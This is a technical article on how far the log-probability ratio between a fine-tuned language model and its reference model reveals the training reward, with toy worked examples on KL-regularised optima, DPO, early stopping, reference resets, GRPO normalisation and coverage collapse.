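# Reading a reward from the log-ratio of a fine-tuned language model whose training stopped short of the optimum

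## What would the log-ratio say about the reward if training had reached the optimum?

A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt and the text so far and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and usually then to imitate examples of good answers. Later, they fine-tune it with reinforcement learning to raise the probability of responses that earn a high score. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model, and the actions are its responses or individual tokens.

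The score is the training reward, written r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In mathematics or programming, it may come from a checker that compares answers or runs tests.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen model from which fine-tuning starts, and the tuned policy, π, is the model when training stops. Their log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Anyone with both models can compute it without the reward model. Under the standard training objective, the log-ratio of an optimal policy equals the reward, up to a scale and a constant. Real training stops before the optimum, so the log-ratio depends on both the reward and the path that training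 took.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training a language model only to maximize reward tends to ruin it. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model trained only to avoid toxic text, which can collapse into producing a single nonsensical but harmless sequence. A reward model is also accurate only on text similar to its training data. The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for diverging from the initial model.

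The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the responses that the tuned policy itself produces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

It is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the training objective is then

maximise over π:  E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E stands for an average over responses drawn from π, and β, the KL penalty coefficient, is the price per unit of divergence. Only π varies. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the reward model and the reference both stay fixed.

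For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is excellent but rare, with reference probability 0.05 and reward 1.0. B is good and common, with probability 0.60 and reward 0.8. C is common but worthless, with probability 0.35 and reward 0. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives A. When the penalty has weight β = 0.1, an exact formula gives the best policy.

To find it, note that the KL term is itself an average over π, so the whole objective fits under one average:

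E_{y∼π}[ r − β log(π/π_ref) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

minimise over π:  E_{y∼π}[ log( π / (π_ref exp(r/β)) ) ].

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity π_ref exp(r/β), except that the latter does not sum to one over the possible responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs that and defines a proper distribution:

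π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting it back gives, for every policy π,

objective(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy, the KL-regularised optimum. Korbak and colleagues proved the result in this form, and they note that an earlier RLHF paper by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had mentioned the optimum without deriving it. The derivation above follows the appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, though a real network can't quite do that.

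π* is an exponential tilt of the reference policy: it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(λ × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one. The multiplier λ, the tilt strength, equals 1/β at the optimum, which is 10 in the toy case. The weights come to 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1101 for A, 0.60 × e⁸ ≈ 1789 for B and 0.35 for C. Their sum, Z, is about 2890, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.381, 0.619 and 0.0001. Average reward rises from 0.53 under the reference policy to 0.876.

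B is still the most likely response at the optimum, although A has the higher reward. B started out twelve times as likely as A, and A's extra 0.2 of reward multiplies its odds against B by only e², or about 7.4. A tuned model's raw probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what it was rewarded for until we divide them by the reference policy's probabilities.

### Reading the reward back

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

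r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this inversion, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats it as the starting point of the family of methods that followed. The first term on the right, β times the log-ratio, is the reading, an estimate of the reward that requires only the two models and β.

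| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.381 | 2.031 | 0.203 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.619 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.0001 | −7.969 | −0.797 |

The reading for A is 0.2 higher than the reading for B, which is 0.8 higher than the reading for C. These differences equal the differences between the rewards.

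Every reading in the table is 0.797 below the true reward. This gap is β log Z, which can't be computed from the two models because Z is a sum over the rewards themselves. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policy whenever they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so no other method could recover the gap from the policy either. Readings therefore can't be compared across prompts. A reading of 0.2 on an easy question and a reading of 0.2 on a hard one can stand for quite different rewards. The sign of a reading also doesn't reliably show the sign of the reward. A reading of zero means that the reward equals β log Z, which is why B has a reading of almost zero and a reward of 0.8.

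Someone who has both models but doesn't know β can't recover the scale of the reward either. Log-ratio gaps of 2 and 8, for example, fit reward gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 with β = 0.1 just as well as reward gaps of 2 and 8 with β = 1. The log-ratios still give the order of the responses by reward and the proportion between the gaps (one to four here).

The unknown constant matters little when comparing responses to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of human choices between two responses, the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO replaces the rewards in this model with readings, so the constant cancels and developers can fit the policy directly to human preferences without an explicit reward model (a separate network that outputs scores). The reward that a policy's own log-ratio defines in this way is called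 its implicit reward.

### Single tokens

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and it is tempting to treat each token's share as the reward for that token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what it is instead. Treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as a state s, the next token as an action a, and the text with that token added as the next state s′. Write V*(s) for the best value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach from s onward. At the optimum,

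β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, which measures how much better it is to write this token than to be in state s before choosing a token. A token can have a large positive or negative log-ratio even if it earns no reward of its own.

The toy case shows this if A begins with one token while B and C share a different first token and differ at the second. All the reward comes at the end. V* is 0.797 at the prompt, as before, and 0.754 after the token that B and C share, because A is no longer possible. That first token therefore has a reading of −0.043, although it earns no reward. B's second token has a reading of 0.8 − 0.754 = 0.046, and the two add up to B's reading of 0.003 in the table. The intermediate values of V* always cancel like this, because each is added once and subtracted once. The readings over a whole response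 therefore sum to the total reward minus V* at the prompt, which equals β log Z.

Token-level readings also carry a wider ambiguity than readings of whole responses. Adding to the reward any function of the next state minus the same function of the current state leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so infinitely many token-level rewards fit the same pair of models. The log-ratio picks out one of them, the advantage. (It can still be informative: when Rafailov and colleagues planted a false salary and job title in a summary, the per-token readings of a DPO-trained model singled out the planted words, though this is a hand-picked illustration.)

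All of this assumes that writing a token has only one possible result, the same text with that token added at the end. The assumption fails for an agent, a language model that calls tools and talks with users over many turns, because the next state includes a search result or a reply that the model did not write. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents. In the formula, V*(s′) becomes an expected value over the possible next states. The intermediate terms then no longer cancel, because the previous log-ratio contains the average value over those states, while the next one contains the value of the state that actually occurred.

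Suppose an agent calls a search tool that returns the right page half the time and an error otherwise. After the right page the agent can only finish with a reward of 0.9, and after an error only with 0.1. The log-ratio of the call reflects the average, 0.5, in both cases. The later steps add nothing, because the reward is already settled once the tool responds. So the two episodes have the same total reading, although luck makes their rewards differ by 0.8. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, had already warned that the equality between reading and reward fails for individual episodes once the environment is random. Oh and colleagues add that the advantage formula still holds exactly at every step. They use it to score the steps of agents built from released models, where its usefulness is an empirical question.

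They describe the advantage as the merit of an action relative to the average action at that point, which is not quite right. V* is a little lower than that average because it subtracts the KL penalty. In the toy case, the average reward under π* is 0.876 and V* is 0.797, so a typical response from the optimal policy has a slightly positive advantage.

### When the policy is not the optimum

Everything so far concerns π*. For any other policy π, one line of algebra is enough: multiply and divide by π* inside the logarithm, and use the inversion on the part that contains π*. The result is

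β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − β log Z(x) + β log [π(y|x) / π*(y|x)].

The reading equals the reward, minus the usual constant for the prompt, plus a reading error, β log(π/π*). This holds however training went. The error is positive where the tuned policy π gives a response more probability than the optimum π* would, and negative where it gives less.

Suppose training in the toy case stops with probabilities of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. This is a success by the ordinary standard, since average reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.78 and C has almost disappeared. The readings are 0.018 for A, 0.041 for B and −0.217 for C. They wrongly rank B above A, and they shrink the gap between B and C from 0.8 to 0.26. The identity accounts for both distortions. The reading error is −0.185 for A, 0.037 for B and 0.580 for C, and each observed gap differs from the true one by the difference between the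 two errors. C has by far the largest error because the optimum would make it several hundred times rarer than this policy does, so a response that training has yet to suppress looks much better than it is.

Xie and colleagues give a version of the identity that splits the error by token. Any policy corresponds to a set of scores for the possible next tokens, and each score implies a forecast of the reward still to come. The Bellman error at a token is the difference between that forecast and the sum of the reward received there and the value forecast from the next state. Up to a constant for the prompt, the reading is the total reward plus the sum of these errors. The errors are all zero at the optimum, but elsewhere they add up over the response, and there is no general reason for them to cancel.

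An awkward corollary of the identity is that every policy, fully trained or not, is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, defined as β times its log-ratio. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum returns the same policy, because the exponential undoes the logarithm, π_ref cancels and Z equals one. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) state this result explicitly in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same conclusion for single tokens, adding that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

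The half-trained policy above is therefore also optimal for rewards of 0.018, 0.041 and −0.217. From the two models alone, one cannot tell whether training stopped short of the optimum for the original reward or reached the optimum for this one. Even a model that its developers fine-tuned on poetry, without any reward, has a log-ratio and is optimal for the reward that the log-ratio defines. To tell that training was unfinished, one needs other information, such as the training reward's scores on a few responses, or at least its general form. For example, if the reward came from a checker that returns only 0 or 1, all correct responses to a prompt have the same log-ratio at the optimum, so any spread among them is error.

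The shortfall is easy to find when the true reward is known. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model (GPT-2-large) to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 runs with various methods and settings, and measured average reward and KL divergence from the reference after every 100 training steps. One of the methods was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm then standard in RLHF. At the same KL divergence, PPO's policies earned less reward than DPO's, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. For any β, no policy can earn more reward than π* without diverging more from the reference, because it would then score higher on the objective that π* maximises. The PPO policies were therefore short of the optimum, and their log-ratios contained reading error. Rafailov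 and colleagues invented DPO and were testing a rival method on one small task, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current training runs, but its existence is hard to dispute.

Four causes can keep a policy from reaching π*. Early stopping, even with ideal updates, leaves the policy tilted toward the reward less than the objective calls for. Limited data leaves most possible responses without a score or comparison, so their probabilities depend on how the network generalises. Clipping, a rule within PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set factor of its value under the policy that produced the batch. With function approximation, one set of weights produces the probabilities for every prompt, so a change meant for one response also changes the probabilities of others, and the network may be unable to represent π*.

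## If training stops early but every update is ideal, can the reward still be read?

Early stopping is the easiest of these four causes to study alone. Suppose that developers know the exact reward of every response, the model can change each response's probability independently, and every update moves the policy in the best direction, but training ends too soon. Anyone who has the reference and fine-tuned models can still rank the responses to a prompt by reward and recover the ratios between the reward gaps, losing only the scale. This is possible because ideal updates move the policy through a series of exponential tilts of the reference, all by the same reward.

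### What makes an update ideal

Gradient ascent improves a network by moving its weights a short way in the direction that raises the objective fastest. That direction depends on how the designers laid out the weights, because two sets of weights can be far apart and give nearly the same probabilities, or close together and give very different ones. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring a step by how much it changes the policy's output probabilities and following the direction that is steepest by that measure. Kakade reported large improvements on simple problems and on Tetris.

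Mirror descent reaches the same update by another route. At each step it picks the policy that gains most on the current objective, minus a charge for moving away from the present policy π_k:

π_{k+1} = the π that maximises  E_{y∼π}[g_k(x, y)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k).

Here η is the step size, and g_k = r − β log(π_k/π_ref) is a response's reward minus its current penalty. Liu, Li and Wei (2025) describe the general method in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* and note that, when its penalty is a KL divergence, it becomes the natural policy gradient for a softmax policy with a separate adjustable score for every action.

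This is the penalised problem from the previous section with new names: π_k stands in for the reference, g_k for the reward and 1/η for β. The solution therefore has the same form. The new policy is π_k exp(η g_k), rescaled to sum to one. Taking logarithms and writing L_k for the log-ratio of π_k to π_ref gives

L_{k+1} = (1 − ηβ) L_k + η r + a constant for the prompt.

Each update keeps a fraction 1 − ηβ of the old log-ratio and adds η times the reward. The log-ratio starts at zero, so after one step it is ηr, after two it is ηr + (1 − ηβ)ηr, and it remains a multiple of r forever. After t steps the policy is a tilt of the reference with strength

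λ = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) / β.

As the steps get smaller, this approaches λ(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, where t is the sum of the step sizes. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) derives the continuous version directly. The reward raises the log-ratio at a constant rate while the penalty reduces it in proportion to its size, and the two balance at λ = 1/β. Without a penalty, λ = t, which in the discrete version is η times the number of steps.

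The two versions differ little in practice. With β = 0.1, five steps of size 1 give λ = 4.10, fifty steps of size 0.1 give 3.95, and the continuous flow gives 3.93. (Very large steps are another matter. When ηβ = 1 a single step lands exactly on the optimum, and between 1 and 2 the tilt strength overshoots 1/β and swings around it before settling.)

Tan and Hong also show that, with the natural gradient, every prompt has the same tilt strength at any given moment, regardless of how often it appears in the training data. An ordinary gradient multiplies each prompt's update by its frequency, so common prompts dominate, but the natural gradient divides that factor out. The result assumes a model that can adjust each prompt separately, which a real network cannot do.

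*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that policy gradient methods converge to the best policy when the policy class contains it, and gives weaker guarantees for restricted classes. For the natural gradient without a penalty, Liu and colleagues summarise the known rate as an error of order 1/T after T steps, regardless of the number of states and actions. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) adds an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. It proves that the error then shrinks by a constant factor at each step over a wide range of learning rates, provided the value of each action is computed exactly. In the formula for λ, the remaining distance to 1/β is likewise multiplied by a constant, 1 − ηβ, at each step.

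Convergence proofs describe the end of training, but a reward read earlier also depends on the path training takes. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study policies whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that, under an update resembling the natural gradient, the remaining gap in the penalised objective falls like exp(−(t − 1))/β. The update corrects for overlap between features but leaves out the probabilities of the responses. Under the conditions of their theorem, each response's score therefore moves in proportion to its current probability, so rare responses lag behind and the policies before convergence are generally not tilts by the reward. The theorem also needs at least as many features as there are pairs of prompt and response. No language model has as many weights as there are texts it could write,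 although Nika and colleagues call the requirement unrestrictive because one can always construct other features.

### The running example, stopped at t = 5

For the same three responses with β = 0.1, stopping the continuous flow at t = 5 gives a tilt strength of (1 − e^−0.5)/0.1, or about 3.93, compared with 10 at the optimum. The weights are 2.56 for A, 13.97 for B and 0.35 for C, and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities below.

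| Response | Reward | Probability at t = 5 | Optimal probability | Log-ratio at t = 5 | Reading at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.152 | 0.381 | 1.109 | 0.111 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.828 | 0.619 | 0.322 | 0.032 |
| C | 0 | 0.021 | 0.0001 | −2.826 | −0.283 |

The readings differ by 0.079 between A and B and by 0.315 between B and C. The true gaps are 0.2 and 0.8, so the reading recovers 39% of each and keeps their one-to-four ratio. This share is always βλ, which equals 1 − exp(−βt). The reading error is −0.61 times the reward, plus a constant. Because the error varies only with the reward and cancels only part of it, it cannot change the order.

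Ideal early stopping cannot produce the policy from the previous section that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. The reward read from that policy ranks B above A, and no positive tilt strength gives that ranking.

A developer watching the usual curves might well stop at t = 5. Average reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.814, which is 82% of the way to its value at the optimum. The full objective, reward minus penalty, has made 92% of its total gain and stands at 0.776, against a maximum of 0.797. Yet the log-ratio has moved only 39% of the way to its final value. Further training would mostly shift probability from B to the slightly better A and reduce C from 2% to 0.01%, and neither change affects the average reward much. A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that the log-ratio has reached its final scale.

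A single response's probability can also rise and then fall during an ideal run. Tan and Hong show that, as λ grows, a response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. B's probability therefore rises while the average is below 0.8, peaks at about 0.83 near t = 4, and then falls to 0.619. Its log-ratio rises and falls with it, and only the gaps between responses' log-ratios grow steadily.

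### A short run with a weak penalty looks like a finished run with a strong one

The stopped policy has λ = 3.93. So does the exact optimum for a penalty of β = 0.254, since 1/0.254 is 3.93. The two runs give every response to every prompt the same probability, and no test on the finished models can separate them. Other combinations lead to the same place:

| Penalty β | Training stops at | Tilt strength | Reading gap between A and C (true gap 1.0) |
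|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t = 3.93 | 3.93 | 0 |
| 0.01 | t = 4.01 | 3.93 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | t = 5 | 3.93 | 0.393 |
| 0.254 | the optimum | 3.93 | 1.000 |

Recovering the scale of the reward requires knowing β, as the previous section showed. After early stopping, it also requires knowing the amount of training, which matters more when the penalty is weaker. The reading returns half of each gap at t = 0.69/β and 95% at t = 3/β. Reaching 95% takes 30 units of training for β = 0.1 and 3,000 for β = 0.001. While βt is small, λ is close to t whatever the penalty, so the scale of the log-ratio mostly reflects how long training ran.

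The t in these formulas is the total size of the idealised updates, but a training log records the number of optimiser steps and their learning rates. Converting these into t is hard for a real network. If the reward gap between two responses is known, it can be used to set the scale without a log.

### Resetting the reference

So far the reference has stayed fixed, but some developers periodically reset it to the current policy, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model. If each round between resets reaches its own optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), and T rounds multiply them by exp(Tr/β). Zhang and Zhang (2026) write in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* that T exact rounds at β equal one at β/T. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*,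 with η in place of 1/β.

Resets change the scale in the opposite direction from early stopping. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 end at λ = 10, which is the optimum of the running example. Multiplying the log-ratio of the final model to the original by the stated β of 1 would give gaps of 2 and 8 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. Comparing the final model with the last round's reference would give the correct gaps, but developers seldom release that intermediate model. If each of T rounds also stops early, after time t, the total λ is T(1 − exp(−βt))/β. With frequent resets, this approaches the total training time, which is the value λ would have without a penalty.

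Huang and colleagues recommend resets because ordinary gradient ascent against a fixed reference can drive the probabilities of the best responses almost to zero before recovering them, a kind of failure that belongs in the next section. With resets, a strong penalty can keep each round easy while the gains accumulate. Their theorem requires each round to end within a KL divergence of 1/(64 C T² log(eT)) of its target, where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best response. For response A in the running example, C is 20, so ten rounds would each have to finish within about 2.4 millionths. This condition is sufficient, and training may do well without meeting it. Meeting it guarantees high average reward and a decent chance of producing the best responses, but a small KL divergence still leaves room for large errors in the log-ratios of responses that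 the policy rarely produces.

Real rounds are far from exact. Zhang and Zhang trained models on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates, resetting every 160, with β = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Fifty exact rounds would give a tilt strength of 5,000. Even one exact round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the model would almost never fail on a problem it had any realistic chance of solving. But their procedure trains only on problems where the model gives both right and wrong answers, and halts with an error if it cannot find enough of them. The runs finished, so the early rounds must have stopped far short of their targets. The composition rule is therefore a poor guide to the actual tilt strength of these models.

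The resets still made a large difference. Zhang and Zhang's method averaged 46.58% over five mathematics benchmarks with resets (the mean of three runs) and 32.96% with a fixed reference (a single run). Methods that perform this much better are likely to spread, and where they are used, a published value of β means little without the schedule of resets.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

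Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO that is common in training on mathematics and code, changes the reward's scale separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless because it shifts every reward for the prompt by the same constant. The division multiplies every reward gap for the prompt by the same factor, though the factor differs between prompts. An ideal path is therefore still a series of tilts by the true reward within each prompt.

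Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy answers correctly with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the difference in push between right and wrong answers is 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. This difference is 2 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.05, so a hard prompt at first builds up tilt more than twice as fast as a medium one.

That advantage doesn't last, because p changes during training. In the continuous flow without a penalty, p has the exact solution p(t) = sin²(arcsin √p₀ + t/2), where p₀ is the starting probability. At t = 0.5, the hard prompt, which started at p = 0.05, has λ = 1.62, and the medium prompt, which started at 0.5, has λ = 1.04. By t = 1.5 the order has reversed, with 3.7 for the hard prompt and 6.7 for the medium one. The model now answers the medium prompt correctly almost every time, so the standard deviation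 is tiny and dividing by it inflates the small difference that remains. Without the division, both prompts would have λ = 0.5 at t = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 at t = 1.5.

Small groups weaken this effect. With eight responses per prompt, the number Zhang and Zhang use, a prompt at p = 0.05 yields no correct answers 66% of the time, and a group with identical rewards gives no push in either direction. The scale still depends on the prompt's difficulty, but it follows the formula less closely.

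Even a finished run has this problem. With a penalty, the push and pull balance where λ equals 1/β divided by the standard deviation, which isn't the optimum of the original objective. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out solving a prompt half the time, the idealised push exceeds the pull at every tilt strength. So if the model came from GRPO, a larger log-ratio gap on one prompt than on another is weak evidence of a larger reward gap. Zhang and Zhang list several later variants (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) that change GRPO's sampling, its normalisation or the way it combines probability ratios, so knowing only that a model was trained with a method from this family isn't enough to tell whether its log-ratio gaps can be compared across prompts.

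### Rewards that change during training

If developers retrain the reward model partway through, or add a term that discourages long answers, the log-ratio combines all the rewards used so far. Under the continuous flow, a reward applied at time s contributes to the log-ratio at time t with weight exp(−β(t − s)), so the penalty makes older rewards count less. Without the penalty, β is zero and the rewards add up with equal weight.

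Suppose the running example trains for five units on the original reward and then for five more on a revised one that lowers A from 1.0 to 0.6. With β = 0.1, the final log-ratio is 2.39 times the old reward plus 3.93 times the new one. B's log-ratio is now 0.31 higher than A's, whereas the second phase alone would have made it 0.79 higher. With β = 0, both phases have a weight of 5, and A and B tie exactly, although neither reward scores them equally. The log-ratio still records a reward exactly, but that reward is a weighted sum of the two, which neither phase used to score responses.

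### Tokens and several steps

The same adding-up happens within a single response even if the reward never changes. When training treats each token as an action, how much an update changes a token's probability depends on the expected reward after that token, which rises as the policy improves. In Liu and colleagues' update, each step multiplies an action's probability by exp(η × its current estimated value). Over many steps, the log-ratio of a token becomes the sum of its values under the successive policies, up to a constant for the state. Subtracting each policy's average turns these values into advantages.

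For ordinary text, this causes no trouble at the level of whole responses. With exact values and small steps, the advantages of a response's tokens at any one moment add up to its reward minus the policy's current average, because the intermediate values cancel. The whole response therefore follows the same tilt as before. (For agents, whose tools and users respond unpredictably, the values don't cancel, for the reason given in the previous section.)

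Stopping early shrinks the readings for single tokens by different proportions. As before, A begins with its own token, while B and C share a first token and differ at the second. At t = 5, the reading for B's second token is 0.043, or 95% of its reading at the optimum, while the reading for C's second token is −0.271, only 36% of its reading at the optimum. The gap between the two possible first tokens is 50% of its final size. The proportions differ because the stopped policy is the exact optimum for β = 0.254, so its token log-ratios reflect the advantages under that stronger penalty. A stronger penalty makes it harder to avoid C after the shared first token, which lowers the value of that token from 0.754 to 0.690.

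The order of tokens can change too. If A's reward were 0.7, the stopped policy would favour A's first token, because 0.7 is more than 0.690, while the optimum would favour the shared one. So even after ideal updates, a token-level reading from an unfinished policy can rank the wrong token first, though the whole-response readings from the same policy are in the right order.

Inexact values add a further term to the log-ratio. Liu and colleagues analyse updates that use running estimates, improved by one step at a time, instead of exact values. They prove that the policy's value still approaches the optimum at a rate of order 1/T from any starting estimates. Uneven errors in the estimates change the policies, although adding the same amount to every starting estimate does not. Each early estimate has the same weight in the sum as the later, better ones, so without a penalty to make them fade,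 the early errors stay in the log-ratio after the estimates have become accurate.

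## What changes when updates are ordinary gradient steps on shared weights?

Ideal updates add the same multiple of the reward to every response's log-ratio, so stopping early changes only the scale. Developers instead train language models with ordinary gradient steps, which update each response in proportion to how often the model already produces it. Because all responses depend on the same weights, an update to one also changes others. Either effect can put the log-ratios in the wrong order, even when the rewards and gradients are exact.

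### One logit per response

The simplest policy is a table with one adjustable score, or logit, for each response. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. On such a table, an ordinary gradient step of size η changes a response's logit by

η × (its current probability) × (its advantage),

where the advantage is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. A natural-gradient step would change it by η × advantage. The extra factor appears because the model learns about a response only when it writes it, and it writes a rare response rarely.

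In the running example the average reward starts at 0.53. The table shows the first small step, per unit of step size.

| Response | Reference probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Log-ratio, ordinary step | Log-ratio, ideal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.024 | −0.010 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.35 | −0.53 | −0.186 | −0.219 | −0.53 |

A is the best response and has the largest advantage, yet its probability falls. Its logit rises, but B's rises seven times as fast, and the softmax subtracts the probability-weighted average rise (0.033) from every response's. That average is larger than A's own rise, so after one step A's log-ratio is negative, and A looks worse than a response whose probability did not change. The KL penalty does not affect this step, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference.

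The same error occurs with a right-or-wrong checker. Suppose responses A and B are correct and earn 1, while C earns 0. The first step gives log-ratios of −0.030 for A, 0.163 for B and −0.275 for C. The gap between A and B is entirely error, and it comes only from how likely each response was before the step.

Further training repairs the damage slowly. The next table shows this for the original rewards under continuous ordinary gradient ascent with β = 0.1, where t is again the sum of the step sizes.

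| t | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Readings (A, B, C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050, 0.600, 0.350 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.043, 0.813, 0.145 | −0.016, 0.030, −0.088 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.034, 0.925, 0.041 | −0.039, 0.043, −0.213 | 0.77 |
| 97 | 0.076, 0.907, 0.018 | 0.041, 0.041, −0.299 | 0.80 |
| Optimum | 0.381, 0.619, 0.0001 | 0.203, 0.003, −0.797 | 0.88 |

A keeps losing probability until about t = 25, and its reward reading doesn't catch up with B's until about t = 97. The ideal run ranked the two correctly from the start and had recovered 95% of every reward gap by t = 30. Average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the misranking. At about t = 83 the probabilities are 0.06, 0.92 and 0.02, close to the first section's stopped policy of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. No ideal update could have produced that policy.

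A step in one of the proofs by Huang and colleagues shows that each gradient step moves a response's reading error toward the policy's average reading error, closing a fraction ηβπ(y|x) of the difference. With ideal updates, the fraction is ηβ for every response. For β = 0.1 and a step size η of 1, an ideal run halves the differences in about 7 steps. On a table trained with ordinary gradients, a response whose probability stays near one in a million needs about 7 million steps. This is also why C's reading is still so far from its final value at t = 97, since training suppresses C more slowly as C becomes rarer.

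### How bad can it get?

In the running example, A's probability dropped by about a third and then recovered. Huang and colleagues prove that such a drop can be exponentially large, and call this coverage collapse. Coverage here means the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best response.

The example has a single prompt, a table of logits and exact gradients, so the result can't be due to noise or shared weights. For a chosen tolerance ε of at most 1/64, the best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and starts with probability 1/3. At least 1/ε worthless responses split the remaining probability equally. The algorithm is REINFORCE, which is plain gradient ascent on expected reward and the basis of PPO and GRPO. Steps have size at most 1/5, and the KL penalty can have any strength, including none. The theorem states that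 the probability of the best response must fall to roughly exp(−1/(4√ε)) before the policy can come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there. Expected reward rises at every step of this fall.

The large number of worthless responses causes the collapse. Each one is so rare that its own logit hardly moves. Training can still suppress them by raising the runner-up's logit, which takes probability from every other response, including the best one. The best response's logit rises too, but more slowly because it started half as common as the runner-up, so the gap between them widens. By the time the worthless responses have gone, the average reward is almost 1 − 3ε. The best response then has an advantage of only about 3ε, which the update multiplies by that response's tiny probability.

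With ε = 0.0001, the best response's probability falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training needs at least 57 billion steps to recover. At that low point, its log-ratio is below −21, while the runner-up's is about 1.1. The best response's reward is 0.0003 higher than the runner-up's, but its log-ratio is more than 22 lower. In the part of training that the proof follows, the best response's odds against the worthless responses improve by a factor of less than twelve, so its log-ratio is at most 2.5 above theirs, and a reward read from it would group the best response with them.

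This may not matter to a developer who cares only about reward, since the policy is about 0.0003 short of the maximum, but it is a serious problem for anyone reading rewards from log-ratios. The example is a deliberately constructed worst case. At ε = 1/64 the constants make the guaranteed fall trivial, and the exponential matters only at much smaller tolerances. Huang and colleagues expect something similar in practice because the example is so simple, but they did not test a language model.

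A KL penalty toward the base model does not protect a response that the base model produces one time in six. The KL divergence averages over the responses that the tuned policy produces, so a response that it has stopped producing contributes almost nothing. Dropping a response of probability 1/6 and rescaling the rest adds only log(6/5), or 0.18, to the divergence. The penalty must also be weak, or the optimum would be more than ε short of the maximum reward. In the example, this requires β to be at most about 2.2ε, so for ε = 0.0001, losing the best response adds a penalty of about 0.00004 in units of reward. The penalty's pull on the response grows as the log-ratio falls, but the gradient also multiplies that pull by the response's probability.

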